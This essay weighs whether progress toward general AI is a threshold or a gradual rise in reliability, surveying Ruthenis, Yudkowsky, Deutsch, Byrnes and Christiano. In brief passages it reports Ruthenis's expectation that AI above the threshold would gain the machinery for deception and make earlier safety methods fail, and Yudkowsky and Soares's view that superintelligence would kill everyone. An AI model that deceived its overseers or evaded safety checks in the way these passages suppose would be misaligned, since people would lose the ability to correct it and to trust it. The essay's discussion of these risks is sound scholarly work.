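# Is progress toward general AI a threshold of generality or a gradual gain in reliability?

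## What generality, reliability and a threshold mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do. Forecasters disagree about what separates today's systems from it. Some expect a threshold beyond which a system can handle any kind of problem. Others expect gradual gains in truthfulness, reasoning, memory and planning until people can trust a system to work alone.

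In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model had generated the proof. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released to the public, then formalized and verified it, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Suppose that a system this strong also makes a mistake on one in twenty routine expense claims (an illustrative figure). On the threshold view, these mistakes may be a sign that the system still lacks some general faculty, while on the gradual view the error rate just has further to fall.

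Test scores show a similar contrast. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a workflow with many steps. Researchers use the term "jaggedness" when a system excels at some tasks and fails at others that people find easier. But the two tests differ in difficulty, and an average of 41.4% does not show whether the model fails the same tasks every time, so the gap alone is not enough to choose between the two views.

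In December 2026 the strongest models prove theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, operate computers, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still make mistakes on long tasks with unclear goals, and people check much of their work.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, the program reads a passage of text, predicts the next word, and compares its prediction with the actual next word. An automatic procedure then adjusts the values to make the right word slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over a large share of the text on the internet. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that good prediction takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. For example, the next word in a chemistry textbook depends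 on chemistry. Developers then train the model further on answers that people rate highly and on problems whose solutions a program can check.

An agent is an AI model with tools that acts over many steps to complete a task. The model itself only produces text, so developers wrap it in a second program, often called a harness or scaffold. The model writes a request, for instance to open a web page or run some code. The harness carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished or abandoned. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that an agent has to keep pursuing a goal through many decisions and corrections, whereas a chatbot can succeed with one good answer to one question.

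The harness can greatly affect a score. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an agent in an unfamiliar, game-like environment without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favor judging the whole system, including its built-in tools. They concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

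An agent works without human checks when its output takes effect before anyone has looked at it. A programmer who uses a coding assistant reads the suggested changes and rejects the bad ones, but nobody checks the refunds that a customer-service agent issues on its own before they go out. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that how much reliability an agent needs depends on this difference. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Engineers count improvements in reliability in "nines", each of which is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, as from 90% success to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%.

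### Where "AGI" came from, and why its definitions pull apart

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, but its wider use came from elsewhere. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with broad abilities. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001. The word "general" was meant to distinguish such AI from the narrow AI of the time, such as programs that filtered spam or played chess. Goertzel had doubts about the word because every real intelligence is better at some kinds of problem than at others.

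For years, the vagueness of the term AGI did little harm. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, compares AGI to a cloud that looks like a single point from far away. AI ability turned out to be uneven, so a system can satisfy one definition of AGI years before it satisfies another. If ability had risen evenly, from the level of a schoolchild to that of a doctoral graduate, a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time.

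Some definitions rest on breadth. In the 2000s, Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, applies a generous standard of breadth. He told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt an open-ended set of tasks. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, also cares about breadth but applies a stricter standard, based on how efficiently a system learns skills that its training did not supply.

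A second family measures AI against humans. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead compare AI with a well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten equally weighted areas and score GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. *A Definition of AGI* explicitly leaves economic value aside, and its score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that this approach also does not state whether performance on request is enough or the system must also act on its own.

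OpenAI's charter, by contrast, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires both breadth and the ability to work unsupervised. It also makes AGI depend partly on circumstances outside the machine. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, ask whether a system counts as outperforming people at a job if legal or social obstacles prevent its use there.

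These differences became public when OpenAI released Astra. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Greg Brockman, the company's president, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society observed that neither man named a definition or a test. A critic who uses a different definition can therefore reject the claim without disputing any facts about the model.

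### Capability, generality and reliability

"Capability" and "generality" are narrower and more useful terms than "AGI". Capability is what a system can do, and researchers usually measure it as the average success rate on a set of tasks. Another measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent is likely to complete at a stated rate, such as 50%, where length is the time a human expert would need. Generality is the breadth of tasks that a system can handle, including kinds outside its training. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but has almost no generality.

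Researchers disagree about whether generality comes in degrees. The "Levels of AGI" framework, which DeepMind researchers published in 2023, rates depth of performance and breadth of tasks on separate scales, according to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). Its breadth scale has only two levels, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces these with five, the highest of which covers all human cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, presents the five levels as a direct response to the earlier two.

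Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system performs, how well it withstands small changes in conditions, and how limited the harm is when it fails. An average success rate hides most of this. Imagine two agents that each attempt ten kinds of office task, ten times per kind:

- Agent A gets nine kinds right every time and always fails at the tenth, invoices in foreign currency.
- Agent B can do all ten kinds, but on each of them it fails one run in ten, with no pattern that anyone can see.

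Agents A and B both succeed in 90 runs out of 100. Agent A's manager can send foreign invoices to a colleague and leave the rest alone, while agent B's manager has to check everything. One of the twelve reliability metrics that Rabanser and colleagues propose measures this difference. It takes the share of successful runs for each task, *p*, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages the results. Agent A scores 1 because every *p* is either 0 or 1. Agent B scores 0.64 because every *p* is 0.9. The metric measures only consistency, so an agent that failed every task every time would also score 1. Agent B is arguably the more general of the two, since it can do a kind of task that agent A cannot.

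Success rate does not measure how much harm a failure causes. An agent that fails by stopping with an error message may have the same success rate as one that fails by deleting a customer's records. Some people include reliability in the definition of AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, requires resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to those of human intelligence, so by his definition an erratic system is not AGI, however broad it is.

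### Three senses of "threshold"

A threshold in mechanism is a point where a system starts to work differently inside, for example by acquiring a general reasoning procedure. A threshold in ability is a point where measured performance jumps well above its earlier trend. A threshold in use is a point where a system becomes good enough for a new use, such as working without human checks, even if its ability rose smoothly. None of these implies the others, though people often switch between them.

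Thane Ruthenis, who writes on the forum LessWrong, makes the clearest claim about mechanism. In *a case for the least forgiving take on alignment*, he argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. He also expects a leap in ability, but not necessarily as soon as the system gains general intelligence, because the new reasoning component might at first have few resources and little influence over what the system does. As an example, he points to early humans, who had brains of modern size for thousands of years before they built civilizations. Someone could accept his mechanism and still expect no visible jump if they thought the component would gain influence slowly enough.

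Scores can also jump when the model itself has not changed. Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 points, though both came from the same model in different harnesses. This difference is not a change over time, but if a company released the better harness as an update, its users would see a sudden gain in ability without any new way of reasoning in the model.

A threshold in use can occur even when an agent's performance improves gradually. Suppose human review costs $5 per task and catches every error, while a missed error costs $100. Review is then worth paying for only if the agent fails more than 5% of the time. As the failure rate drifts down from 7% to 4%, the sensible policy switches from checking everything to checking nothing, without any sudden jump in performance. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes an interview in which Brockman described a change of this kind.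 He said that when new models went from handling about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%, AI stopped being a nice extra and became a reason to reorganize work. His figures could equally describe a jump in ability, but his remark about reorganizing work concerns use.

Other people deny that any such moment will come. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will be able to identify afterwards when growth changed, according to 吴 (2026), in the Chinese essay *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI really arriving?"). The writer Jasmine Sun, in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, similarly expects AI to arrive "in fits and starts", and the world to look much the same the day after a company declares that it has achieved AGI. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that four academics, Eddy Keming Chen,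 Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, and David Danks of the University of Virginia, hold that general intelligence is already here and that any exact threshold for it is arbitrary.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI by 2028 or 2029. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he thinks it still requires memory, more consistent reasoning and continual learning, or lasting improvement from experience after deployment, as an employee improves on the job. Toner would rather drop the word AGI and have forecasters name the milestone they think will change things, such as AI that fully automates AI research. The table sorts these positions by the sense of threshold each one involves.

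| View | Who holds it | In mechanism | In ability | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence is all-or-nothing | Ruthenis; on his account also Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth | Asserts | Asserts, perhaps after a delay | Follows from the jump in ability |
| General intelligence is already here | Agüera y Arcas; Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | Not part of the view | Agüera y Arcas: passed, with language; Chen and colleagues: no exact line exists | Not part of the view |
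| Generality comes by degrees | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel; Sun; Karpathy | Not part of the view | Denies a single line | Sun and Karpathy deny a visible break |
| Dependability is what remains | Rabanser and colleagues; Hassabis, in part | Not part of the view | Not part of the view | Asserts: unattended work demands more reliability |
| Particular milestones change how people use AI | Brockman; Toner | Not part of the view | Denies a sharp line for AGI | Asserts |

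## The case that general intelligence is a threshold

### Humans and chimpanzees

The best-known argument for a threshold comes from biology. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only humans have walked on the Moon. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that this comparison "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence. He likened the threshold to a machine becoming far more powerful once it gets its last gear.

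He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, compare the two species' brains in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both species have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra "engineering" module that could explain spaceflight. Human brains have somewhat different wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but the main visible difference is that they are three or four times larger. That growth was slow. Scientific American's *An Unlikely Ascendancy* gives the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that brain volume rose by a tablespoonful every 100,000 years, from about two million to 250,000 years ago. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that gradual changes to a similar brain structure produced a huge difference in ability, and that the same could probably happen with AI.

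The comparison is good evidence that such a gap can open, but weak evidence about its cause. Yudkowsky himself gave reasons for caution in 2008. The two species separated long enough ago for many complex adaptations to build up, so the gap could be the sum of a cascade of changes, which is the explanation he favors in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). He guesses that modeling other minds led to modeling one's own, and then to language, politics and sexual selection for wit. If each change makes the next easier, steady natural selection can produce what looks like a leap. He also considered that the decisive change might have been in motivation, such as greater curiosity, in which case he would not expect AI to show the same jump.

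The argument also rests on a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* compares chimpanzees and leopards, which live side by side and differ in intelligence. Chimpanzees do not control the fate of leopards the way humans control the fate of chimpanzees. Someone who believes in a threshold can answer that neither animal has crossed it. But brain size cannot be the whole explanation, since Neanderthals had large brains too. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that evolution was not selecting for technological ability, so its sudden results may be a poor guide to the work of engineers who aim for useful ability directly.

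Culture is another possible cause. François Chollet argued in 2017 that children who grow up outside human society do not develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky (2017), in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, answered that a brain can need an input to develop an ability without the input containing that ability. The visual cortex needs light in childhood to develop properly, but its genes still specialize it for vision. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that surpassed the human tradition of Go after three days of playing against itself. This example is weaker evidence than it appears, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and most of what human culture passes on has neither.

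### The comparison with nuclear fission

Yudkowsky often uses the first nuclear reactor to illustrate how a small change can have a huge effect. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another. If 1,000 neutrons start a chain, there are about 1,000 × *k*ⁿ after *n* rounds. After 10,000 rounds, that is two or three neutrons if *k* is 0.9994 and about 400,000 if *k* is 1.0006.

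In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite in layers. Fermi calculated that *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. After adding the 57th, the team withdrew the last control rod in stages until *k* reached 1.0006. According to *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, the neutron intensity then doubled every two minutes, and Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, enough for 14 doublings, or a roughly 16,000-fold increase.

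Yudkowsky and Soares stress that neutrons in the pile split atoms the same way before and after *k* passes 1. So the analogy supports the idea that AI's ability could cross a threshold without a new mechanism.

A threshold of this kind can also give some warning. Below *k* = 1, a pile with a steady trickle of stray neutrons settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 at *k* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. This is why the pen on Fermi's chart rose and leveled off several times before it kept rising. One commenter on Ruthenis's post, *a case for the least forgiving take on alignment*, proposed the same formula as a model of general intelligence, in which ability would grow faster and faster as some underlying quantity approached 1, and then diverge.

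Fermi could predict the moment because he had a formula for *k*. One reader of the 2008 post complained that Yudkowsky had no comparable model and offered only a general warning against confident predictions. Another weakness of the analogy is that in a pile, the amount of uranium sets *k* and the number of neutrons grows explosively, whereas in the simplest picture of a self-improving AI, intelligence does both. Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact.

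Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows where a threshold for AI would lie. Reaching it might take a model three or four times larger, or a new architecture and a decade of research. Better long-term memory might be the missing piece, or several abilities might each have to become good enough before they work together. They note that AI models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, if an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is right. This is far more than the difference between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's, so brain sizes can't be used to estimate where AI's threshold would be. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this ignorance as a reason for caution. It is also a reason not to count the fission analogy as evidence that AI has a threshold, since the analogy shows only that a smooth change can have a sudden outcome.

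### Ruthenis's argument that generality is binary

Ruthenis's all-or-nothing view is a stronger claim, because it concerns mechanism. His argument in *a case for the least forgiving take on alignment* begins with Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A program that checks whether the brackets in a formula match will fail when they are nested too deeply if it has only a fixed number of internal states. If it can also write notes to an unlimited memory and read them back, it can handle any depth, and with suitable instructions it can run any other program. Ruthenis takes this as proof that an important ability can be all-or-nothing.

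He also draws an analogy with probability theory, where a few simple requirements for consistent reasoning determine the rules, so anything that reasons correctly under uncertainty has to follow them. Similarly, there may be only one way to be generally intelligent.

Ruthenis then argues that humans are universal in this sense. People can imagine any mathematical object, and they can group many objects into one, as when a long series of chess moves becomes a strategy or a mass of traders becomes a market. A market follows different rules from a single trader, but people can learn those rules too. When a system is too big to hold in mind, they use pen and paper. If everything in the world has a mathematical description, then humans can in principle understand anything.

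Finally, Ruthenis argues that any capable agent needs this ability. An agent's mind is part of the world, so it cannot contain the whole world and has to rely on summaries, such as "a ball" in place of countless particles. The agent cannot know in advance what kinds of object the next summary will involve, so it has to be able to model any kind. Ruthenis concludes that every generally capable agent must be general in exactly the way humans are.

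The mathematics of Turing-completeness is sound, but the claims about humans and agents are much less secure. An octopus also lives in a world larger than its mind, yet it survives without a concept of a market. The argument shows only that an agent needs universal modeling to cope with every environment, which is close to the definition of generality. Ruthenis's evidence about humans is that people have not yet met anything they cannot model, but a commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that someone unable to form an idea would notice only confusion.

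Yudkowsky, whom Ruthenis counts among those who share his view, has also described generality as a matter of degree. His reply to Chollet ranks rules for predicting coin flips by how general they are. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works only for coins with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads at (*h* + 1)/(*h* + *t* + 2) after *h* heads and *t* tails, so it can learn the bias of any coin. But if the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon predicts every flip. Yudkowsky places Solomonoff induction above humans. This ideal method learns any pattern that a short enough program could generate, but no real computer could carry it out.

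Ruthenis thinks this disagreement is largely about words. In his account, all general minds share the same basic algorithm but differ in how much of the rest of the mind it can change. Humans, for example, cannot rewrite their instincts. This reconciles the two positions, but it also means much of the difference in what minds can do comes from something other than the binary property of generality.

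### Why the threshold could pass unnoticed

Ruthenis allows for a delay between when the general mechanism forms and when its effects show. During that delay, learned habits would still determine most of the system's behavior, so researchers would mostly be studying those habits. Safety methods that ignored the new mechanism would seem to work, then fail once it became dominant.

He also doubts that behavior would reveal the mechanism. Suppose someone tells a language model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj. The model answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that string used as a variable. Ruthenis thinks the model has a stored procedure with a blank for the variable's name. This procedure is part of a broader one for solving equations, which is part of one for mathematical reasoning. A model with enough of these procedures could answer almost any question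 without being able to create a new one. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, or accumulated knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something new. In 2023, Ruthenis thought that language models had a lot of crystallized intelligence and no fluid intelligence.

It is difficult to test whether a system has general intelligence. If a model plays a newly invented game well, the game may resemble others it knows. Researchers could instead ask the model to found a new science, but nearly every human would fail that test. A weak general system and a very good system of stored procedures could therefore behave the same way when tested.

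The delay could also be very short. Language models already have far more computing power than Ruthenis thinks a minimal general intelligence needs. If training happened to assemble the mechanism inside such a model, he thinks the model might go from weak to superhuman within a few training steps. He compares this to "grokking", where a network gradually builds a procedure during training and then suddenly becomes much better at a task. But his example of early humans involves a delay of thousands of years, so his view allows almost any delay before a visible jump.

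### Deutsch on universality

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, reached a similar view by a different route. He describes "jumps to universality", in which a modest change lets a system do everything in its domain. In one of his examples, Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, whereas ten digits and a rule about their position can express any number. His book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length, applies the idea to minds. Deutsch guesses that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer and would arrive in one jump from something much less powerful. He thinks a chatbot can get gradually better at imitating humans without getting any closer to thinking.

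Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that thinking means creating knowledge by guessing explanations and then criticizing those guesses. Updating probabilities in light of evidence is not enough, he argues, because it only chooses among existing guesses. Chess programs became stronger by narrowing their search toward a fixed goal, but a thinking being can question the goal, or decide mid-game that an interesting move is better than a winning one. Deutsch infers that adding more and more predetermined functions to a program will never make it general. "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI," according to Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a summary of a talk by Deutsch.

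Deutsch thinks our ancestors were able to think for hundreds of thousands of years in which almost nothing changed, because their societies used creativity to copy customs faithfully and suppressed anything new. If he is right, a species can cross the threshold and produce few visible results for a long time. Human technology would then be evidence that the threshold exists, but it wouldn't show when our ancestors crossed it.

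Deutsch disagrees with Yudkowsky about what lies beyond the threshold. He argues that human brains, given enough speed and memory, can think anything an AGI can, because any universal computer can reproduce the computations of any other. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* credits the biologist John Maynard Smith with the idea that human intelligence came from an evolutionary discontinuity, and argues that the intelligence language made possible then reaches a ceiling. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, reproduces an argument that even if our descendants turned the solar system into a computer, people today could still use physics to work out limits on what it could do, whereas a chimpanzee cannot describe human technology at all.

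On this reading, the jump from chimpanzees to humans happened once and will not be repeated between humans and AI. Yudkowsky's reading ranks chimpanzees, humans and AI on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, calls this the linear model of intelligence. Real AI systems fit the model poorly because their abilities are jagged, strong on some tasks and weak on others.

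### Byrnes on a missing learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, thinks the threshold lies in how a system learns. In his view, the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout, and this algorithm is the main source of human intelligence. He argues that it must be fairly simple because the instructions for building it fit into a small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet people with this same brain design later invented farming, science and computers, none of which has much to do with survival on the savannah.

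Byrnes holds that language models lack this algorithm. They get most of their competence from text that humans have written, whereas humanity as a whole had to work everything out without a teacher. He therefore expects general AI to come from a different kind of learning system, and thinks progress could be very fast once someone finds it. He acknowledges that most safety researchers consider such a scenario extremely unlikely or already refuted.

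One objection is that even the right algorithm would produce little of interest without a rich environment and others to imitate. If so, the limited results of today's brain-inspired programs do not show that an algorithm is missing. Byrnes's side can point to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children developed among themselves in the 1970s and 1980s without adults to teach it. But the children did have one another and a human social world, so the case is evidence of a powerful learning algorithm but does not show that the algorithm is enough by itself.

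Byrnes's version of the threshold is easier to check than the others because it implies that language models will stall short of general intelligence, however large they become. If a language model could learn unfamiliar fields as well as people do, without a fundamentally new way of learning, he would be wrong.

### Simple devices are Turing-complete too

The most obvious problem with Ruthenis's analogy is that Turing-completeness is very easy to achieve. Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that each change based on their own color and their two neighbors' colors, is Turing-complete. So is a computer with a single instruction. The blogger kripken (2026) notes that enough simple artificial neurons are too. In a comment on Ruthenis's post, cfoster0 argued that engineers passed this threshold decades ago with the first general-purpose computers. Since then, progress has come from more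 memory and better programs. If minds are similar, cognition may have a sharp threshold that even many animals passed long ago.

No physical device is strictly Turing-complete, because none has unlimited memory. Ruthenis and Deutsch both answer that people can use pen and paper. But then an AI agent that keeps notes in a file qualifies in the same way. How much a notebook contributes to understanding is also debatable. One participant in the Deutsch discussion said he could probably compute an astronomically large number by hand, given endless time and paper, without understanding the result in any useful sense.

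Ruthenis replied that a general mind needs not only Turing-completeness but also a planning algorithm that can use any new model of a situation right away. His example is a person who has forgotten tic-tac-toe. After hearing the rules again and thinking for an hour, this person can work out that the center square is valuable without playing a game. An animal, he argues, has to learn such things by trial and error. He added that general planning is useful only with a large store of knowledge. In his view, this explains why early AI programs, which had little knowledge, never became general.

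This reply moves the threshold from computation to planning, which cfoster0 did not think helped. AIXI, a theoretical design from 2000, plans with every model that a computer could represent, but practical approximations of it have not led to great advances. Animals also form abstractions and plan with them. cfoster0 argued that humans differ because they have language, which let each generation add to what the last one knew, without any new algorithm. Ruthenis answered that language and culture are impossible without general intelligence, so the two explanations are equivalent. If that is true, we cannot use human history to decide between them, and the analogy with Turing-completeness no longer gives the threshold view much support. The case then depends on whether planning of the tic-tac-toe kind is a single ability or a collection of skills that improve separately.

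### Could a binary property emerge smoothly?

Another commenter accepted that universality is binary but rejected Ruthenis's conclusions. The commenter argued that underlying traits, such as the complexity and breadth of a system's learned procedures, increase smoothly. The system counts as universal once these traits are good enough, but nothing dramatic happens at that point. The commenter thought it plausible that language models had reached it by 2023.

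Learning to read a new alphabet is a rough parallel. Being able to read any word is a yes-or-no property, which a learner gains on the day the last unknown letter becomes familiar, but their reading speed and comprehension hardly change that day.

Ruthenis replied that universality differs because it lets a system's improvement sustain itself. Before the threshold, the system needs outside signals, such as experiments or training rewards, to improve its procedures. Afterwards, it can invent an abstraction, use it to invent the next and continue without help. The commenter agreed that this would create a feedback loop, but asked why it should be so much stronger than existing ones, such as AI that helps researchers build better AI.

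In response, Ruthenis argued that existing data may already contain the answers to many scientific questions, so a system that thinks fast enough would not have to wait for experiments. As evidence he cited protein folding, where AI found better methods than human experts had devised from the available data. But he described this AI as narrow. The example supports his claim that existing data contain undiscovered patterns, but it also suggests that a system can find them without being universal.

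### What the view predicts

As evidence from nature, Ruthenis points out that people can usually work out why an animal does what it does. If no general intelligence existed, he would expect every species to have its own specialized ways of thinking, many of them incomprehensible to humans. An octopus, for example, might repeatedly succeed through plans that no human could follow. But the evidence fits both views. cfoster0 was not surprised that people can understand animals, since everything in nature works by regular mechanisms that patient study can uncover. The world did look incomprehensible to early humans, and it became clearer as knowledge accumulated.

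Ruthenis drew sharper predictions about AI from this view. He expected systems below the threshold to contribute nothing truly novel to research, and any system above it to have the basic machinery for deception and soon be dangerous. In 2023 he saw no scientific breakthroughs from language models and counted this as some evidence for his position, but AI models have since proved conjectures that had long been open.

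A defender could say that these models are already general in the weak sense. In that case they have crossed the threshold without the abrupt leap that was supposed to follow, at least so far. A defender could also reply that the proofs only combine known ideas. Ruthenis anticipated such cases in the comments to his post. He argued that a language model has read far more widely than any person, so it could connect a fact from physics with one from biology without inventing a new abstraction. That may be true, but the threshold then matters less, because systems below it can do valuable research that he thought they could not.

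The second commenter suggested a more controlled test, in which developers remove a whole field, such as complexity theory, from the training data and see whether the model reinvents the field when given the problems that first inspired it. Ruthenis was skeptical of a similar test, in which a model sees only what humanity knew at some past date and tries to make later discoveries. Discoveries from the next few years might only require combining known ideas, while those of the next 80 years would be beyond most people. He granted that a suitable period in between might exist, but doubted that anyone could identify it.

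Even so, some observations short of a jump should lower confidence in the threshold view. A single mechanism would become less likely if researchers studying models' internals kept finding many partly general procedures and no central one that the rest relied on. It would also become less likely if models' ability to learn unfamiliar subjects rose gradually, over several years, from poor to fully human. Ruthenis could explain either result by saying that the mechanism was present but still weak. The more often he had to do so, the less his view would differ in practice from the gradual one.

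### How much of the argument about risk depends on it

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if anyone built it. They say their case does not depend on a threshold, only on AI getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses humans, whether quickly or slowly. They do think thresholds are likely. Humans took millions of years to get "halfway to the moon", as they put it, and two days to do the rest. If AI might develop in a similar way, it would be a mistake to wait until systems are slightly better than people at everything before acting.

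Ruthenis traces his pessimism about most safety research to one belief, that general intelligence is a threshold. He argues that if systems above the threshold think in a new way, lessons from earlier systems will not carry over, and developers will have only one chance to get a general AI's goals right. The second commenter objected that the jump might end below human level, which would leave time to experiment. Ruthenis answered that developers would not recognize such a system as a general intelligence and would keep training it until it was far beyond human level. He still leaned toward odds of survival somewhat better than even.

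Deutsch accepts that general intelligence is a threshold but is not especially worried about AGI. He thinks an AGI would be a person, as dangerous as people can be but no more so, and that it should have full rights and a place in an open society.

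## The case that generality comes by degrees

### A slightly worse version usually comes first

Christiano's doubts about the chimpanzee argument are part of a wider case for gradual progress. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that it is easier to work out how to do something slightly worse than how to do it well. Someone will therefore probably build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI itself, and this weaker system will already change the world a great deal.

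The argument relies on competition. If a better system would make a lot of money, many teams are trying to build it, and one of them will release a version as soon as it is worth paying for. A system could arrive far ahead of everything before it only if all these teams missed the profitable steps in between. Christiano expects the same of generality. If a general reasoning ability is very useful, developers will accept a slow or expensive system to get it early, so the first general systems should be weak.

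Christiano made the claim testable. World output now doubles about every 25 years. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That means growth of about 19% a year, nearly seven times today's rate, before any year of 100% growth. So gradual progress can still be very fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes how it could accelerate without a jump: early AI helps AI researchers a little, later AI helps them more, and eventually AI does most of the research. Christiano doesn't rule out a jump, and by Alexander's account he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

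AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, makes an economic version of the argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. Suppose a gun is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel just over 500 meters per second instead of just under. Manufacturers whose bullets travel at only 100 meters per second will then be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to pass 500. When one of them succeeds, bullet speed may jump, but buyers get little more for their money than before. The argument works only if the threshold's location is known, because AI developers who don't know where it is can't spend in proportion to the value of passing it.

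### What evolution was selecting for

The gap between chimpanzees and humans looks like a counterexample, because a modest biological change seems to have had an enormous effect. Christiano replies that natural selection wasn't selecting for the ability to produce technology. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at designing tools or passing on knowledge, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could go unused for a very long time. AI developers want useful systems, so they are likely to adopt such changes as soon as they find them.

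Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. When the chief executive finally creates one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. They could jump that much only because nobody had been trying to sell anything.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, questioned this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, asking whether developers will pursue every simple, powerful change to their systems. A commenter answered that developers don't have to search better than evolution did, because what matters is what they search for. Culture did little for an ape's short-term fitness, but it is very useful, so even clumsy developers who judged their systems by usefulness would be rewarded for small steps toward culture.

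Yudkowsky thinks chimpanzees are nearly useless for technology because they aren't general. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that our ancestors never practiced, so evolution could not have trained an animal for each of these separately. Brains that evolved to chip handaxes and outwit rivals turned out to be general enough for all of them. He infers that a small change to a mind can bring a very wide gain in ability, regardless of what the process that found the change was aiming for. He grants that the curve of ability should look at least somewhat different when people aim for generality on purpose.

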